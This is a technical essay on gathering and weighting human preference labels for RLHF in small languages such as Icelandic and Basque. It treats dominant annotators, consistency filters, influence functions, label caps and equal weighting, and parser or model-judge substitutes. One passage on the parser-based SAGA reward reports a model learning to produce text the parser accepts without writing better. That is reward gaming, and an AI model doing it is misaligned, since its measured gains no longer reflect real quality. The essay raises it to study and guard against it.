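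Overlap requires a second annotator to label some of the same pairs independently. Disagreement confined to one kind of task often points to a misread instruction, as with the annotator who rejected the correct answer about babies napping in prams because of its grammar. But overlap doesn't reveal which annotator is right, and small languages rarely have much of it. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports 600 judgements of 440 multilingual safety items from 15 submissions in 11 languages. At most 160 items can have had a second judgement, and if each submission covered one language, at least seven languages had only one submission. Respondents endorsed the existing label in 78.2% of judgements. The paper calls this endorsement rather than accuracy, and says that disputed labels need more raters and someone to adjudicate.

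Finally, the builder should talk to the annotators. One person may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical, and each can apply their own reading consistently. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* suggests interviewing 10–20 annotators in a large project, but with seven it is easy to interview everybody. The builder can ask each person to explain the instructions in their own words and then discuss ten of their choices, including some that looked odd in the other checks. Discussing the Aya contributor's first 20 items with them would probably have prevented the other 3,664 mistakes. Interviews are less reliable for finding shortcuts, because annotators may not notice their own or may not want to admit them to whoever pays them.

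The table gives the results to expect from four annotators, each with one strong habit.

| Check | Likes coined words | Misread an instruction | Picks the longer answer | Picks the left-hand answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same pair again | Mostly the same choice | Mostly the same choice | Same choice | Same choice |
| Same pair, order swapped | Mostly the same choice | Mostly the same choice | Same choice | Opposite choice |
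| Share of longer answers | Close to other people's | Depends on the mistake | Close to 100% | Close to 50% |
| Time per item | Normal | Normal | Short | Very short |
| Second annotator | Disagrees over vocabulary | Disagrees on one kind of task | Disagrees where the shorter answer is better | Disagrees on about half the pairs |
| Interview | Annotator gives a reason | Annotator explains the task wrongly | Annotator may not mention it | Annotator may not mention it |

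### Consistent annotators can be wrong

The two annotators who follow a mechanical rule have the best results in the first row. Such a rule gives the same answer every time, so a shortcut can be perfectly consistent. So can a misreading or a taste that nobody else shares. A builder who selects annotators for consistency alone may therefore keep the wrong ones.

One experiment in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* applies this kind of filter to ratings from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the same 150 prompts for harm on a scale from 0 to 100. For each person and each subject, such as self-harm or privacy, the researchers divided the variation in the person's ratings by the variation in random sets of the same person's ratings, and counted a low ratio as consistent. They then split the raters at the median, simulated panels of five, and took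 each panel's majority verdict on whether a prompt scored above 50.

The more consistent half of the raters rated prompts 13.19 points more harmful on average. The paper's headline result is that removing the inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. But its appendix lists 17 flipped verdicts out of 150 (11.3%) when only the consistent half votes, and 11 when only the inconsistent half does. Only the two counts added together come close to 18.6%. Removing the inconsistent raters therefore seems to flip closer to one verdict in nine than one in five, though that is still a lot.

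It is less clear that the filtered verdicts are better. Li and colleagues chose prompts that range from harmless to plainly harmful. A rater who distinguishes mild requests about self-harm from dangerous ones will give varied ratings within that subject, which this measure counts as inconsistency. Giving 95 to anything that mentions self-harm would make a rater look consistent and strict. That shortcut could account for part of the 13-point difference.

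*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* accepts that consistency is necessary but not sufficient, and leaves open whether filtering for it improves a reward model. It also finds that raters' age, education, politics and other traits explain almost none of their inconsistency, so a builder can't avoid inconsistency by recruiting a particular sort of person. In a pool of seven annotators, the filter would remove about three, along with whatever tastes they had.

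### What annotators' shortcuts do to a model

There is older evidence that annotators' shortcuts damage the models trained on their data, but it comes from question writing rather than preference labelling. For *Cascading Biases*, Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar (2022) paid 73 annotators to write 1,225 difficult multiple-choice questions about Wikipedia passages. The researchers logged time and keystrokes and looked for signs of six habits: working fast, writing little, entering the correct option first, taking the answer from the passage's first or last sentence, reusing one's own wording, and copying from the passage.

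Forty-nine annotators attempted puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong, to test whether these signs were related to how people think. Their scores correlated moderately with the signs, and most strongly with a single measure that combined them.

Malaviya and colleagues then trained RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, on questions by the third of annotators who scored highest on that combined measure, and tested it on everyone else's. Accuracy was 83.4%, compared with 86.9% after training on the same number of questions by randomly chosen annotators. In both cases, none of the annotators whose questions were used for testing had written training questions, so the difference isn't due only to testing on new people's questions. Training on the heaviest copiers lowered accuracy by about three points, but training on people who reused their own wording didn't lower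 it.

The signs predicted problems better when the researchers averaged them over all of a person's questions than when they looked at each question separately. You can therefore learn little about an annotator from one ten-second choice, though you may learn a lot from a few hundred. There was no small group of bad workers to remove, since 68% of annotators were in the top quarter for at least one habit. The researchers found no sign that people took more shortcuts on later questions, but they had asked annotators to stop at about 32, so this is weak evidence about how carefully A will choose by the 3,000th label.

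### Tracing the effect of each label

Builders can also start from the model and ask which labels are pulling it in an unwanted direction. Influence functions estimate this without retraining the model once for every label. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, adapted them to reward models. The builder first needs a reference set, a small collection of preference pairs with trusted labels. The influence of a training pair d is then

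influence(d) = −∇L(ref)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(d)

The formula is easiest to read from the right. ∇ℓ(d), the gradient of the pair's own loss, gives the direction in which this label pushes the model's parameters. H describes the curvature of the loss over the whole training set, and multiplying by its inverse gives the expected change in the parameters, which is small where the other labels tightly constrain them. Multiplying by ∇L(ref) then gives the change in loss on the reference set. A positive result means giving the pair slightly more weight would make the model worse at predicting the reference labels, and a negative result means the opposite.

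H is far too large to calculate for a language model, so Min and colleagues approximated it. They also compressed each pair's gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. For 100,000 pairs, compressing the gradients took about 11 hours, and calculating influence took another minute and a half.

They tested the method by planting bad labels in 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. In one version they flipped 6.56% of the labels, about 980, to make the longer answer win. In another they flipped 4.17%, about 630, to make the more flattering answer win. The reference set for length had 2,629 pairs in which the shorter answer won, and the set for flattery had 171 in which the less flattering answer won.

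A randomly chosen flipped pair had a higher influence score than a randomly chosen unflipped one 80% of the time for length and 71% for flattery, where guessing would give 50%. Other ways of scoring pairs, such as the reward model's own uncertainty or the distance between a training pair and the reference pairs, reached about 60%. Min and colleagues also asked GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both since superseded, to judge the pairs directly. At the same rate of false alarms, influence functions found more of the flipped labels than either model, although GPT-4o came close on length.

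Planted errors are tidier than real ones, so the researchers also ran the method on the original labels and had people examine the 100 pairs with the most harmful scores. These reviewers judged 47 pairs mislabelled, 38 correct and 15 a tie. In a random 100, they judged 13 mislabelled, 69 correct and 18 a tie. The method is clearly good at finding labels worth rechecking, but deleting everything it flags would be a mistake, since more than a third of the flagged labels were correct.

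### From labels to people

Min and colleagues score individual labels, but a builder who knows who gave each label can add up the scores for each annotator. The total measures how far that person's labels pull the model away from the reference set. Dividing it by the number of labels they gave yields the average pull per label, which allows a fair comparison between annotators who labeled different amounts.

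The example about email is simple enough to calculate by hand, because the model has only one parameter, the score gap. If P is the pooled preference for the coined word, pᵢ is annotator i's preference and q is the preference in the reference set, the average influence of annotator i's labels is

(P − q)(pᵢ − P) / (P(1 − P))

P is 0.66 here. The table compares a reference set that favours the coined word half the time with one that favours it 90% of the time. Positive numbers mean a person's labels do harm.

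| Annotator | Labels | Average, q = 50% | Total, q = 50% | Average, q = 90% | Total, q = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3,000 | +0.17 | +513 | −0.26 | −770 |
| B | 750 | −0.26 | −193 | +0.39 | +289 |
| C to G, each | 250 | −0.26 | −64 | +0.39 | +96 |

With the first reference set, A is the problem. With the second, which A would probably produce if asked to compile one alone, A is the only good annotator and the other six are harmful, even though nobody's training labels have changed. The calculation measures disagreement with whoever chose the reference labels, and it can't show that those people were right.

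The same is true of the experiment on length. Min and colleagues built a preference for concise answers into the reference set, so an annotator who sincerely likes detail would score as badly as one who doesn't read. In another experiment, they simulated an expert, Alice, and used her 432 labels as the reference for correcting a non-expert, Bob. Bob's agreement with Alice rose by 15.8%. But Alice was the expert only because the researchers had defined her that way. She and Bob differed only in how much weight they gave to qualities such as correctness and verbosity, whereas real annotators may also disagree about which answer is correct.

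An influence score is also a first-order estimate of the effect of slightly changing a label's weight. The totals therefore don't reliably predict what would happen without someone as prolific as A, but they can help a builder decide whose labels to examine first.

A reference set can be small. Min and colleagues could still detect the planted bias with 50 pairs. But the set has to resemble the training data. The figure for length fell from 80% to 62% when they took the reference pairs from a different English dataset, and a translated English set would probably do even worse in Icelandic. It would be better to have several speakers other than A agree on 50 local pairs, and to record who they were.

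### When the annotator's state changes the labels

We have so far assumed that each annotator has one fixed habit, but Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that the same person may judge differently under sustained stress. They propose that distressed annotators come to favour answers that offer immediate, unconditional emotional validation and postpone practical advice. Such a preference doesn't fit neatly under taste, error or shortcut, because the annotator sincerely prefers the answer at the time but might not choose it a month later.

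The paper proposes a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but has no data from annotators. Most of the evidence it cites for psychological strain comes from content moderators, who see far more violent and abusive material than most people who compare chatbot answers. Its planned pilot would compare three versions of an open language model on 200 prompts, some about grief or loneliness and others neutral. This would test whether the authors can measure the predicted style of answer, but it couldn't show that annotators' distress caused that style.

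Their arithmetic is still useful for a small pool. If a fraction f of the labels come from people under strain, and strain raises their chance of picking the validating answer by δ, the pooled preference for that answer rises by f × δ. If f is 20% and δ is 15 percentage points, both invented for illustration, a preference of 50% becomes 53% and the score gap rises by 0.12. With β at 0.1, tuning would multiply the odds of the validating answer by about 3.3. In a team of a thousand equally active people, 200 would have to be under strain to produce this shift, whereas in the seven-person pool A alone could produce it by labelling 1,000 pairs during a bad month.

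Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose using timestamps and annotator IDs to look for drift in the labels. Preferences might shift within a long session or over several months, and several people might change at once after a shared event. If strain is the cause, the shift should be larger for prompts about distress than for neutral ones. The builder first has to rule out changes in the topics, the instructions and the model that wrote the answers. Repeated pairs make this easier because the prompt and both answers stay the same. If A reverses many choices about grief between March and June but hardly any about grammar, the builder should ask how A has been, and have A or someone else judge the affected pairs again.

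## Collecting labels when few annotators exist

The surest way to reduce annotator A's influence is to find more annotators, and a small language may have more willing ones than a builder expects. One public project attracted about 1,680 Basque speakers in two weeks, while Miðeind had about 40 people for Icelandic, even though Basque has only two or three times as many speakers.

### Whom to recruit

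HiTZ, a research centre at the University of the Basque Country, had built a family of Basque chatbots and wanted to know which was best. It opened a website where anyone could compare them, instead of hiring a few experts. The Basque magazine Argia's report on the call for volunteers, *txatbot hoberenaren bila*, describes public participation as essential because Basque has so much less data than the dominant languages. *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (Sainz, Perez and colleagues, 2025) reports 12,890 comparisons in 14 days.

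Basque speakers of any level could join if they were at least 14 and stated their education and how well they knew the language. Each participant typed a question or command (the organisers suggested asking how to make a potato omelette) and received answers from two of 21 chatbots. They then chose which answer had better content and which had better Basque, with ties allowed on each. If the two choices conflicted, they also chose which answer was better overall.

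Asking about language and content separately avoids the problem of the annotator who rejected a correct answer about napping babies because of its adjective endings. It also showed that HiTZ's largest Basque model trailed OpenAI's GPT-4o mostly in content, while a single overall question would have shown only that it was behind. The model scored 1083 for language, practically level with GPT-4o at 1093 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1082. For content, it scored 1127, against 1183 for GPT-4o.

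HiTZ used these labels to rank chatbots, not to train one. It has released them as the first Basque preference dataset, but nobody has yet shown what a reward model would learn from them. Some of the 21 chatbots wrote very poor Basque, so many of the comparisons probably reflect broken grammar more than Basque speakers' preferences between two good answers.

The arena also offered prizes based on how much people contributed. This increased participation but also attracted dishonest users who answered in bulk to win. The organisers looked for them with automatic rules and manual checks, and banned those they found. They had also warned participants that anyone who failed the control questions would be left out of the raffle.

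The average participant made fewer than eight comparisons, but the published breakdown is only by education and language level. If 20 honest enthusiasts had each made 30 comparisons a day for the whole fortnight, they would have supplied 65% of the labels, everyone else would have averaged fewer than three each, and the effective number of annotators would be about 47. That is far below 1,680, but much better than the 2.5 of the seven-person example. Publishing a stable pseudonym for each participant would show the actual shares.

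Wide recruitment also doesn't guarantee a representative pool of annotators. Most of the Basque participants had at least a bachelor's degree and a high or native level of Basque. The builder may still have to seek out speakers whom wide recruitment misses, such as fishermen.

The main alternative is to hire through a company. For the multilingual part of HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues used the translation company Translated to find annotators fluent in each language. They publish the percentage of these annotators in each country, including 7.1% in South Korea, 5.0% in Italy and 4.4% in Japan, but not how many people judged each language. The country figures are useful for a language spoken in several places. For example, the 2.1% in Benin presumably judged French, which adds some of the variety that Singh and colleagues feared French data might lack.

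That project required annotators to justify each choice in 10 to 50 words of English, which rules out speakers who don't write English. Those speakers are likely to be older and less mobile, and most labelling pools already lack such people, so a builder working in a small language should accept explanations in that language. Translated's annotators also called answers nearly equal more often than the annotators another company supplied for the English tasks. Wang and colleagues suspect that the two companies trained people differently or that the prompts were easier. If training was the cause, hiring more people through the same company would reproduce the habit.

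### How many labels to accept from one person

If no more annotators can be found, the builder can limit how many labels each one contributes. In the seven-person example, a limit of 750 labels, three times the median annotator's total, affects only A and leaves 2,750 of the 5,000 labels. A's share falls from 60% to 27%, and the effective number of annotators rises from 2.5 to 5.3.

Discarding 45% of the labels reduces the typical error from differences between people from 0.157 to 0.109, according to the variance formula based on the count of labels. Sampling noise rises from at most 0.7 percentage points to at most 1.0, so the smaller set still gives a better estimate of what speakers want. The pooled preference for the coined word for email drops from 66% to 46%, and the score gap goes from +0.66 to −0.15.

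The last column of the table assumes, as before, that β is 0.1 and that the starting model uses both words equally often.

| Most labels from one person | Labels kept | Effective number | Error from differences between people | Score gap | Use of the coined word after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 5,000 | 2.5 | 0.157 | +0.66 | 99.9% |
| 1,500 | 3,500 | 3.9 | 0.126 | +0.23 | 91% |
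| 1,000 | 3,000 | 4.8 | 0.114 | 0 | 50% |
| 750 | 2,750 | 5.3 | 0.109 | −0.15 | 19% |
| 500 | 2,250 | 6.2 | 0.100 | −0.27 | 6% |
| 250 | 1,750 | 7.0 | 0.094 | −0.47 | 0.9% |

The first reductions in the limit bring most of the statistical benefit. Lowering it from 750 to 250 loses another 1,000 labels and reduces the error by only 1.5 points. But the tuned model's choice of word changes completely between limits of 1,500 and 750, both of which are reasonable. The builder should therefore set the limit before looking at the annotators' preferences, because afterwards it is easy to justify whichever limit gives the result the builder wanted.

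With these seven people, no limit on labels per person brings the error below 0.094, but adding people can. If the project used the money saved on A's 2,250 extra labels to pay nine new annotators for 250 labels each, it would again have 5,000 labels, but the effective number of annotators would be 12.5 and the error would be 0.071.

Real projects seem to limit each annotator's pace more often than their total. Butenko's *Modeling human preference* describes collecting judgments on 1,242 answer pairs with support from the data company Toloka. The team limited annotators to 30 tasks a day to prevent bias, because some people were completing many more than others. A task took 10 to 15 minutes on average, so 30 would fill five to seven and a half hours. The limit stops people from rushing, but one person doing 30 tasks a day could still have judged every pair in 42 days. A daily limit keeps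 one person from dominating only if the project is short or has plenty of other annotators.

The limit also has to apply within each subject. If A uses all 750 labels on official letters and nobody else judges any, A still decides how the model writes them.

Sometimes the labels lost to a limit matter more than the balance gained. Suppose the disputed pairs are about set phrases in letters to the tax office. A writes such letters for a living and picks the correct phrase 90% of the time, while the other six rarely see one and pick it 30% of the time. These percentages are the same as for the word for email, so the limit again moves the gap from +0.66 to −0.15, and the reward model then favours the wrong phrase. A limit reduces the influence of a purist and of the only skilled writer in the pool in the same way, so the builder needs the earlier checks for taste, error and shortcut before deciding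 where to apply it.

A limit also achieves little where speakers hardly differ. For adjective endings, where the standard deviation between speakers is 0.05, it would reduce the error only from 3.1 points to 2.2. I would limit A's labels on vocabulary, formality and humour, but not on grammar.

Announcing the limit in advance is better than discarding labels afterwards, though weighting can preserve some of the value of labels already collected. If A knows about the limit, A can spend the remaining time writing prompts or finding other annotators. Having A train the new annotators is riskier, because they may pick up A's preferences along with the instructions.

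### How many items to label twice

Labelling the same pair twice uses a judgement that could have gone to a new pair. With 2,750 judgements available, a builder who followed Wang and colleagues' minimum of three per sample would cover only 916 pairs.

The builder can use fewer judgements on overlap by having all seven people judge the same 100 pairs and giving every other pair to one person. The shared pairs take 700 judgements and leave 2,050 for the other pairs, so the dataset covers 2,150 pairs. If two annotators agree on about 70% of the shared pairs, the margin of error is roughly nine points either way. That is precise enough to show that A differs from the others, but not to rank the other six. The average over the shared pairs also gives each person equal weight, because everyone judges all of them, and the builder can compare it with the average over the whole dataset.

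It is better to include plenty of pairs whose two responses differ in vocabulary, formality or length than to choose all 100 pairs at random. If one pair in 20 differs in the word for email, a random set of 100 would contain only about five such pairs.

How much overlap a project needs depends on how much its annotators disagree, and published agreement figures vary widely. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, Wang and colleagues report 0.857 for their multilingual samples, but this was after filtering, so it overstates how well people agreed at first. In *SAGA*, Fakharzadehjahromy, Wiman and colleagues (2026) asked five Danish speakers which of two endings to a sentence was better, with three of them judging each pair. Their agreement was only 0.12 on a similar scale.

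When agreement is that low, one person's choice is weak evidence of what another speaker would choose. The builder should use the remaining budget to add people, even if each judges only a few dozen pairs. If agreement on the shared pairs is high, one label per pair is enough.

### Who writes the prompts

In the earlier example, A wrote and judged every prompt about official business, and the gap for the coined word on those prompts was +2.20.

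It takes almost no extra work to fix this by having everyone write prompts and letting the software assign them at random for judging. With the 750-label limit, A would then judge about 27% of the pairs on every subject, and the expected gap would be −0.15 for both official business and everyday chat. A might still write most of the prompts, so the dataset would contain many official letters, but A's taste would no longer determine how the model writes them.

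Assigning comparisons to annotators at random fails when only one of them understands the subject. The Basque arena's two questions, one about content and one about language, offer a way around this. For example, a lawyer can judge the content of Icelandic answers about inheritance, while someone without legal knowledge judges which answer reads more naturally.

Participants in the Basque arena judged their own prompts, so each person's taste is tied to their own interests. This matters much less with more than a thousand people than with seven. Having participants write their own prompts also produced questions that a translated list would probably have missed. The arena's rankings closely matched models' scores on a test of Basque culture, even when the test was in English. Sainz and colleagues think this is because participants asked so much about local matters.

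Ready-made prompts are hard to find for a small language. Wang and colleagues took their multilingual prompts from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared before April 2023, and chose languages roughly in proportion to how common they were there. All 13 are widely used. The researchers suspect that these prompts were fairly easy, because people asked the weaker models of the time for simpler things. A builder working in Icelandic or Bodo will mostly have to ask speakers to write new prompts.

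### What to pay for

Anthropic's experience with its paid workers suggests paying annotators by the hour rather than per label. A raffle can also be harmless if each person's chances stop growing after, say, 20 comparisons. It would still attract people without rewarding them for answering in bulk.

Careful judgements are expensive. Butenko's annotators rated each pair on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, and explained each rating in two or three sentences. At 10 to 15 minutes a pair, 2,750 labels would take 460 to 690 hours, or roughly $13,000 to $19,000 at the $28 an hour that the Community Alignment project paid. Asking annotators only to choose between two answers would cost much less, but would also make shortcuts harder to spot.

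Some of the money should go on training annotators. Butenko's annotators began with five practice tasks and received detailed feedback on each one. For someone who will label 250 pairs, five practice tasks add only 2% to the work, and they can reveal a misread instruction before it affects the real labels. The team also kept improving its guidelines. For example, annotators found "naturalness" hard to judge, so the team told them to look out for stock openings such as "Certainly!"

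Treating annotators fairly can make it harder to recruit widely. The company Translated pays at least the local minimum wage and restricts new sign-ups so that its workers don't spend unpaid hours competing for jobs. This helps its current workers but keeps the pool small. A project could recruit more widely and still be fair by promising each newcomer a fixed number of paid hours.

### Substitutes for scarce annotators

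Builders who can't find enough annotators often use preferences translated from English, automatic grammar checks or other language models. All three can supply thousands of labels, but each has its own biases.

#### Translated preferences

Corral, Sarasua and Saralegi (2024), in *Pipeline Analysis for Developing Instruct LLMs in Low-Resource Languages*, adapted an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to Basque. They trained it further on Basque text, then taught it to follow instructions and aligned it with human preferences, using machine-translated English datasets for the last two steps. Those two steps together improved its instruction following by 24 points.

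The evidence for that gain comes from one native speaker, who marked the models' answers to 100 translated instructions as correct, partially correct or wrong. Relying on one person worries me less here than it would for a question of taste, since most speakers would probably agree on whether an answer followed the instruction. But the shortage of people is still hard to escape, because a project that needs no Basque speakers to supply its preferences still needs some to check whether it worked.

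Translation can also reverse what a label means. Sainz and colleagues had a model translate English instructions into Basque, and it turned "Translate this sentence to English" into a request to translate the sentence into Basque. If that happened to the prompt in a preference pair, the label would reward an answer in the wrong language.

Translated pairs also contain few of the choices that only local speakers can make. If the translation system always renders "email" as *tölvupóstur*, no pair will offer a choice between that word and *ímeil*. The pairs will still reflect English annotators' preferences for detail or politeness, but the translation system will determine the vocabulary.

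English preferences may be good enough for safety. Sainz and colleagues took versions of Llama already trained on English preferences and trained them further on Basque text and English instructions. The 70-billion-parameter version broke safety rules on 4% of unsafe prompts in both Basque and English. The 8-billion-parameter version broke them on 24% in Basque and 16% in English. The test had only 50 prompts, some of them safe, so these figures are rough. Still, a builder with a large model and few annotators might test its safety first and save the annotators for questions of language and culture.

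#### Parsers

Fakharzadehjahromy and colleagues make preference pairs without any annotators, using a parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of a sentence. Their method, SAGA, gives a language model the first few words of an Icelandic sentence and has it write 16 continuations. Greynir, an Icelandic parser, checks each one. A continuation in which no sentence parses scores −1. Any other scores

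R = 0.8 × (0.5 + 0.5 × c × s) + 0.2 × m

Here c is the fraction of sentences that parse, s is the parser's average score for them on a scale from 0 to 1, and m measures how varied the vocabulary is. The highest-scoring continuation becomes the chosen answer and a clearly worse one the rejected answer. SAGA keeps the pair only if their scores differ by at least 0.15, so that a small parsing error is less likely to reverse the label. For example, a continuation with two sentences that both parse, an s of 0.7 and an m of 0.9 scores 0.86. If only one sentence parses and s and m stay the same, the continuation scores 0.72. SAGA would discard a pair with these two scores because they differ by only 0.14. DPO then trains the model on the remaining pairs.

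With a small model of 1.3 billion parameters, the share of continuations that Greynir could parse rose from 70.4% to 88.7%. The share that a separate parser, not used in the reward, could parse rose from 75.8% to 80.3%, although the researchers used that parser to choose some settings. Icelandic speakers preferred the trained model's continuation in 80% of comparisons, excluding ties. Danish speakers did so in 69%, and Norwegian speakers showed no real preference, at 52%, in a test of a different model.

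The Icelandic speakers rated the new continuations as more fluent, but their grammar ratings rose by only 0.01 on a five-point scale. Since the reward was mostly about grammar, it is not obvious what the training improved. The training also lowered the model's share of exactly right answers on an Icelandic reading test from 24.5% to 14.3%.

A model can also learn to produce text the parser accepts without writing better. When the training method kept generating and scoring new text, Greynir could parse 82.7% of continuations, but the separate parser's figure fell to 71.8%, below where it had started. So a builder needs a second check that is never used as a reward in training.

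Even a perfect parser would favour some usages over others, and its grammar, like the labels, is the work of a few people. Many Icelanders say *mér langar* for "I want", with the pronoun in the dative, although schools teach the accusative *mig langar*. Greynir is built to reject errors of case, and Fakharzadehjahromy and colleagues warn that rewards based on such parsers encode the standard written language and may penalise dialects and older usage. A purist annotator might choose *mig langar* nine times in ten, whereas a parser that accepts only the standard form would favour it every time.

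#### Model judges

A language model asked to choose the better answer has to judge more than grammar. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (Arabov and Khaybullina, 2026) tested language models as judges in Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia. Three native speakers and three open judge models of 7 to 8 billion parameters used a scale from 1 to 5 to rate 100 texts written by six language models.

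| What they rated | Correlation between judges and speakers |
|---|---|
| Grammar | 0.46 |
| Coherence | 0.33 |
| Correctness of the language | 0.16 |

The last figure could easily be due to chance (p = 0.11). The speakers agreed with one another fairly well on all three questions, so disagreement among them doesn't explain it. The judges also used much less of the scale than the speakers did. Their average marks for the six models ran from 1.89 to 2.89, while the speakers' ran from 1.16 to 3.82.

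On correctness, the judges scored GPT-2, an old and very small model, above the much stronger YandexGPT (2.66 to 2.56), while the speakers scored YandexGPT far higher (3.82 to 2.33). Preference pairs made from the judges' scores would have trained a model towards the worse Bashkir.

The judges were small models trained mostly on Russian and English, so their results are weak evidence of what the best current models can do. Fakharzadehjahromy and colleagues tried stronger judges on 25 pairs of Icelandic continuations. Anthropic's Fable 5 preferred the trained model in 83% of cases, close to the 80% rate among native speakers on other pairs. Google's older Gemini 2.5 Pro preferred it in only 54% of the same 25. Neither figure is precise with so few pairs, but a builder's conclusion about the trained model could have depended on which judge they used. Before relying on a judge, it helps to compare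 its choices with those of several speakers on the 100 shared pairs.

A judge that passes this test still counts as one annotator. If the builder adds 5,000 of the judge's labels to the 2,750 from people, the judge supplies 65% of the dataset, a larger share than A ever supplied. The effective number of annotators falls from 5.3 to 2.3, slightly lower than before A's labels were limited.

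## Correcting for a dominant annotator in training

After collecting the labels, a builder can still reduce annotator A's influence by changing how training uses them. Several methods do this, but none makes it possible to tell from A's labels alone how far other speakers share A's preferences.

### The limit on every method

Suppose A supplied every label. Let g be the score gap that speakers in general would produce between the coined and the borrowed word for email, and let b be A's annotator effect on the same scale. The log-odds that A picks the coined word are then g + b. For any number c,

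(g + c) + (b − c) = g + b

so the values g + c and b − c give every label the same probability, and therefore the same loss, as g and b.

A picks the coined word in 90% of these pairs, so g + b is 2.20. If Icelandic speakers all share that taste, g is 2.20 and b is zero. If they lean towards the borrowed word as much as the other six annotators do, g is −0.85 and b is 3.05. More labels from A would make the estimate of the sum more precise, but they wouldn't help us tell which explanation is right.

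A second annotator helps only if the two people's labels are comparable. The coined word suits an official letter better than a chat, so each pair j has its own general gap, gⱼ. If A and C both judge pair j, their log-odds are gⱼ + b(A) and gⱼ + b(C), and the difference is b(A) − b(C). If A judges only letters and C only chats, the 3.05-point difference between them could come from the annotators, the kind of text or both. Assigning pairs at random gives both annotators the same mix of texts on average, so their labels are comparable even if they don't judge the same pairs.

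Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, prove this for any number of annotators. The overlap can form a chain, in which A shares a pair with B and B shares another with C, as long as the two answers in each shared pair differ in the feature. If the pool splits into two halves with no such pair in common, nobody can compare the halves. More overlap makes the comparison more precise. If 20 shared pairs differ in the word for email, the difference between A and C has a standard error of about 0.9, so a difference of 3.05 is easy to detect. With five such pairs, the standard error is about 1.8.

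Even with complete overlap, the labels determine only the differences between annotators' effects, because adding one point to every effect and subtracting one from g leaves every probability unchanged. To estimate g, the builder has to make an assumption, usually that the effects average zero because the pool is a fair sample of speakers. That gives a g of −0.41, with A at +2.61 and the other six at −0.43 each. But if all seven picked up the same habits at the same university, g still includes those habits.

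Outside information can replace the assumption. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) use it to solve a related problem in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*. Their reward model learns an average score and a spread for each answer, but doubling all the scores and spreads leaves the preference probabilities unchanged. To fix the scale, they add two coarse labels to individual answers, one for whether the answer passes a low bar and one for whether it passes a high bar.

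The equivalent for A's taste is a small panel of other speakers. If 20 randomly chosen Icelanders each judged ten pairs that differ in the word for email, the typical error in the estimated preference would be at most about 6.6 percentage points, assuming the same spread between speakers as in the earlier calculations. Those 200 judgements would give more information about speakers in general than A's 3,000.

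### Weighting each person equally

The simplest correction multiplies the loss on each label by a weight, so that every annotator has the same total influence. With seven annotators and 5,000 labels, each label from an annotator who supplied n labels gets a weight of 5,000/(7n), which is 0.24 for A, 0.95 for B and 2.86 for each of C to G. The same weights work for a reward model and for DPO.

*Judging with Confidence* (2025) defines the population preference for a pair of answers as the average, over people drawn at random, of each person's chance of preferring the first to the second. Equal weighting aims to estimate this quantity, using the seven annotators in place of the population. It gives the coined word 38.6%, which restores the gap of −0.47.

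The cost is that uneven weights waste some of the labels. Kish's effective sample size, a formula from survey statistics, measures how many equally weighted labels would give the same sampling noise:

effective labels = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

Here the weights add up to 5,000 and their squares to (5,000/7)² × (1/3,000 + 1/750 + 5/250), or about 11,050. Dividing 5,000² by 11,050 gives about 2,260.

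| Weighting | A's influence | Score gap | Effective labels | Error from differences between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every label equally | 60% | +0.66 | 5,000 | 0.157 |
| By square root of each person's total | 34% | +0.02 | 3,710 | 0.110 |
| Every person equally | 14% | −0.47 | 2,260 | 0.094 |

Equal weighting cuts the effective number of labels by more than half, which raises the sampling noise from 0.7 points to 1.1, but it reduces the error from differences between people by more than six points. For labels already collected, it is also better than a cap, because a cap of 250 labels per person would balance the seven people just as well but keep only 1,750 labels.

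Annotators with few labels cause more trouble. Suppose an eighth person labels 20 pairs and leaves. Equal weighting gives that person an eighth of the total influence, and each of their labels counts 150 times as much as one of A's. The effective number of labels drops from 2,260 to about 890.

Equal weighting also gives careless contributors more influence. If G clicks at random while everyone else picks the correct adjective endings 95% of the time, equal weighting raises G's influence from 5% to 14% and lowers the gap in favour of correct grammar from 2.55 to 2.05. The builder should check G's answers on repeated pairs before giving G equal weight.

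Equal weighting also does nothing within a subject that only A labelled, such as official letters, where the gap would stay at +2.20.

One alternative, used in *RE-PO* (2025), is to estimate each annotator's reliability and give noisy annotators less weight. On MultiPref, a public preference dataset that records which of 227 annotators gave each label, most annotators' estimated reliability was close to perfect, but a smaller group scored well below that.

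Inferring annotators' reliability from their labels is risky when one person dominates a small pool. The labels have to be compared with some standard, and the obvious one is the model fitted to all of them. On the word for email, that model matches A's labels 90% of the time and the other six annotators' labels only 30% of the time, so A would look like the one careful annotator and gain even more weight.

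*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives a weight to each comparison instead of each person. A weight of 1 leaves the label as it is, 0.5 makes it uninformative and 0 reverses it. That suits accidental clicks, but when A supplies most of the labels, such a method could also reverse six people's sincere choices of *ímeil*.

### Partial pooling

Treating the newcomer with 20 labels as equal to A gives that person too much influence, and a pooled fit gives them almost none. Partial pooling is a compromise. It estimates each person's preference from their own labels, then moves the estimate towards the group average if those labels are few. The weight on a person's own labels is

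weight = τ² / (τ² + V)

where τ² is the variance between people and V is the sampling variance of this person's estimate.

In this example, τ is again 0.25 and one pair in 20 differs in the word for email. A has judged 150 such pairs, C about 12 and the newcomer just one. If V takes its maximum value, which is 0.25 divided by the number of these pairs the annotator has judged, the weights are 0.97 for A, 0.76 for C and 0.20 for the newcomer. If the newcomer chose the coined word, their raw preference for it is 100%. With a group average of 38.6%, partial pooling lowers that to 51%.

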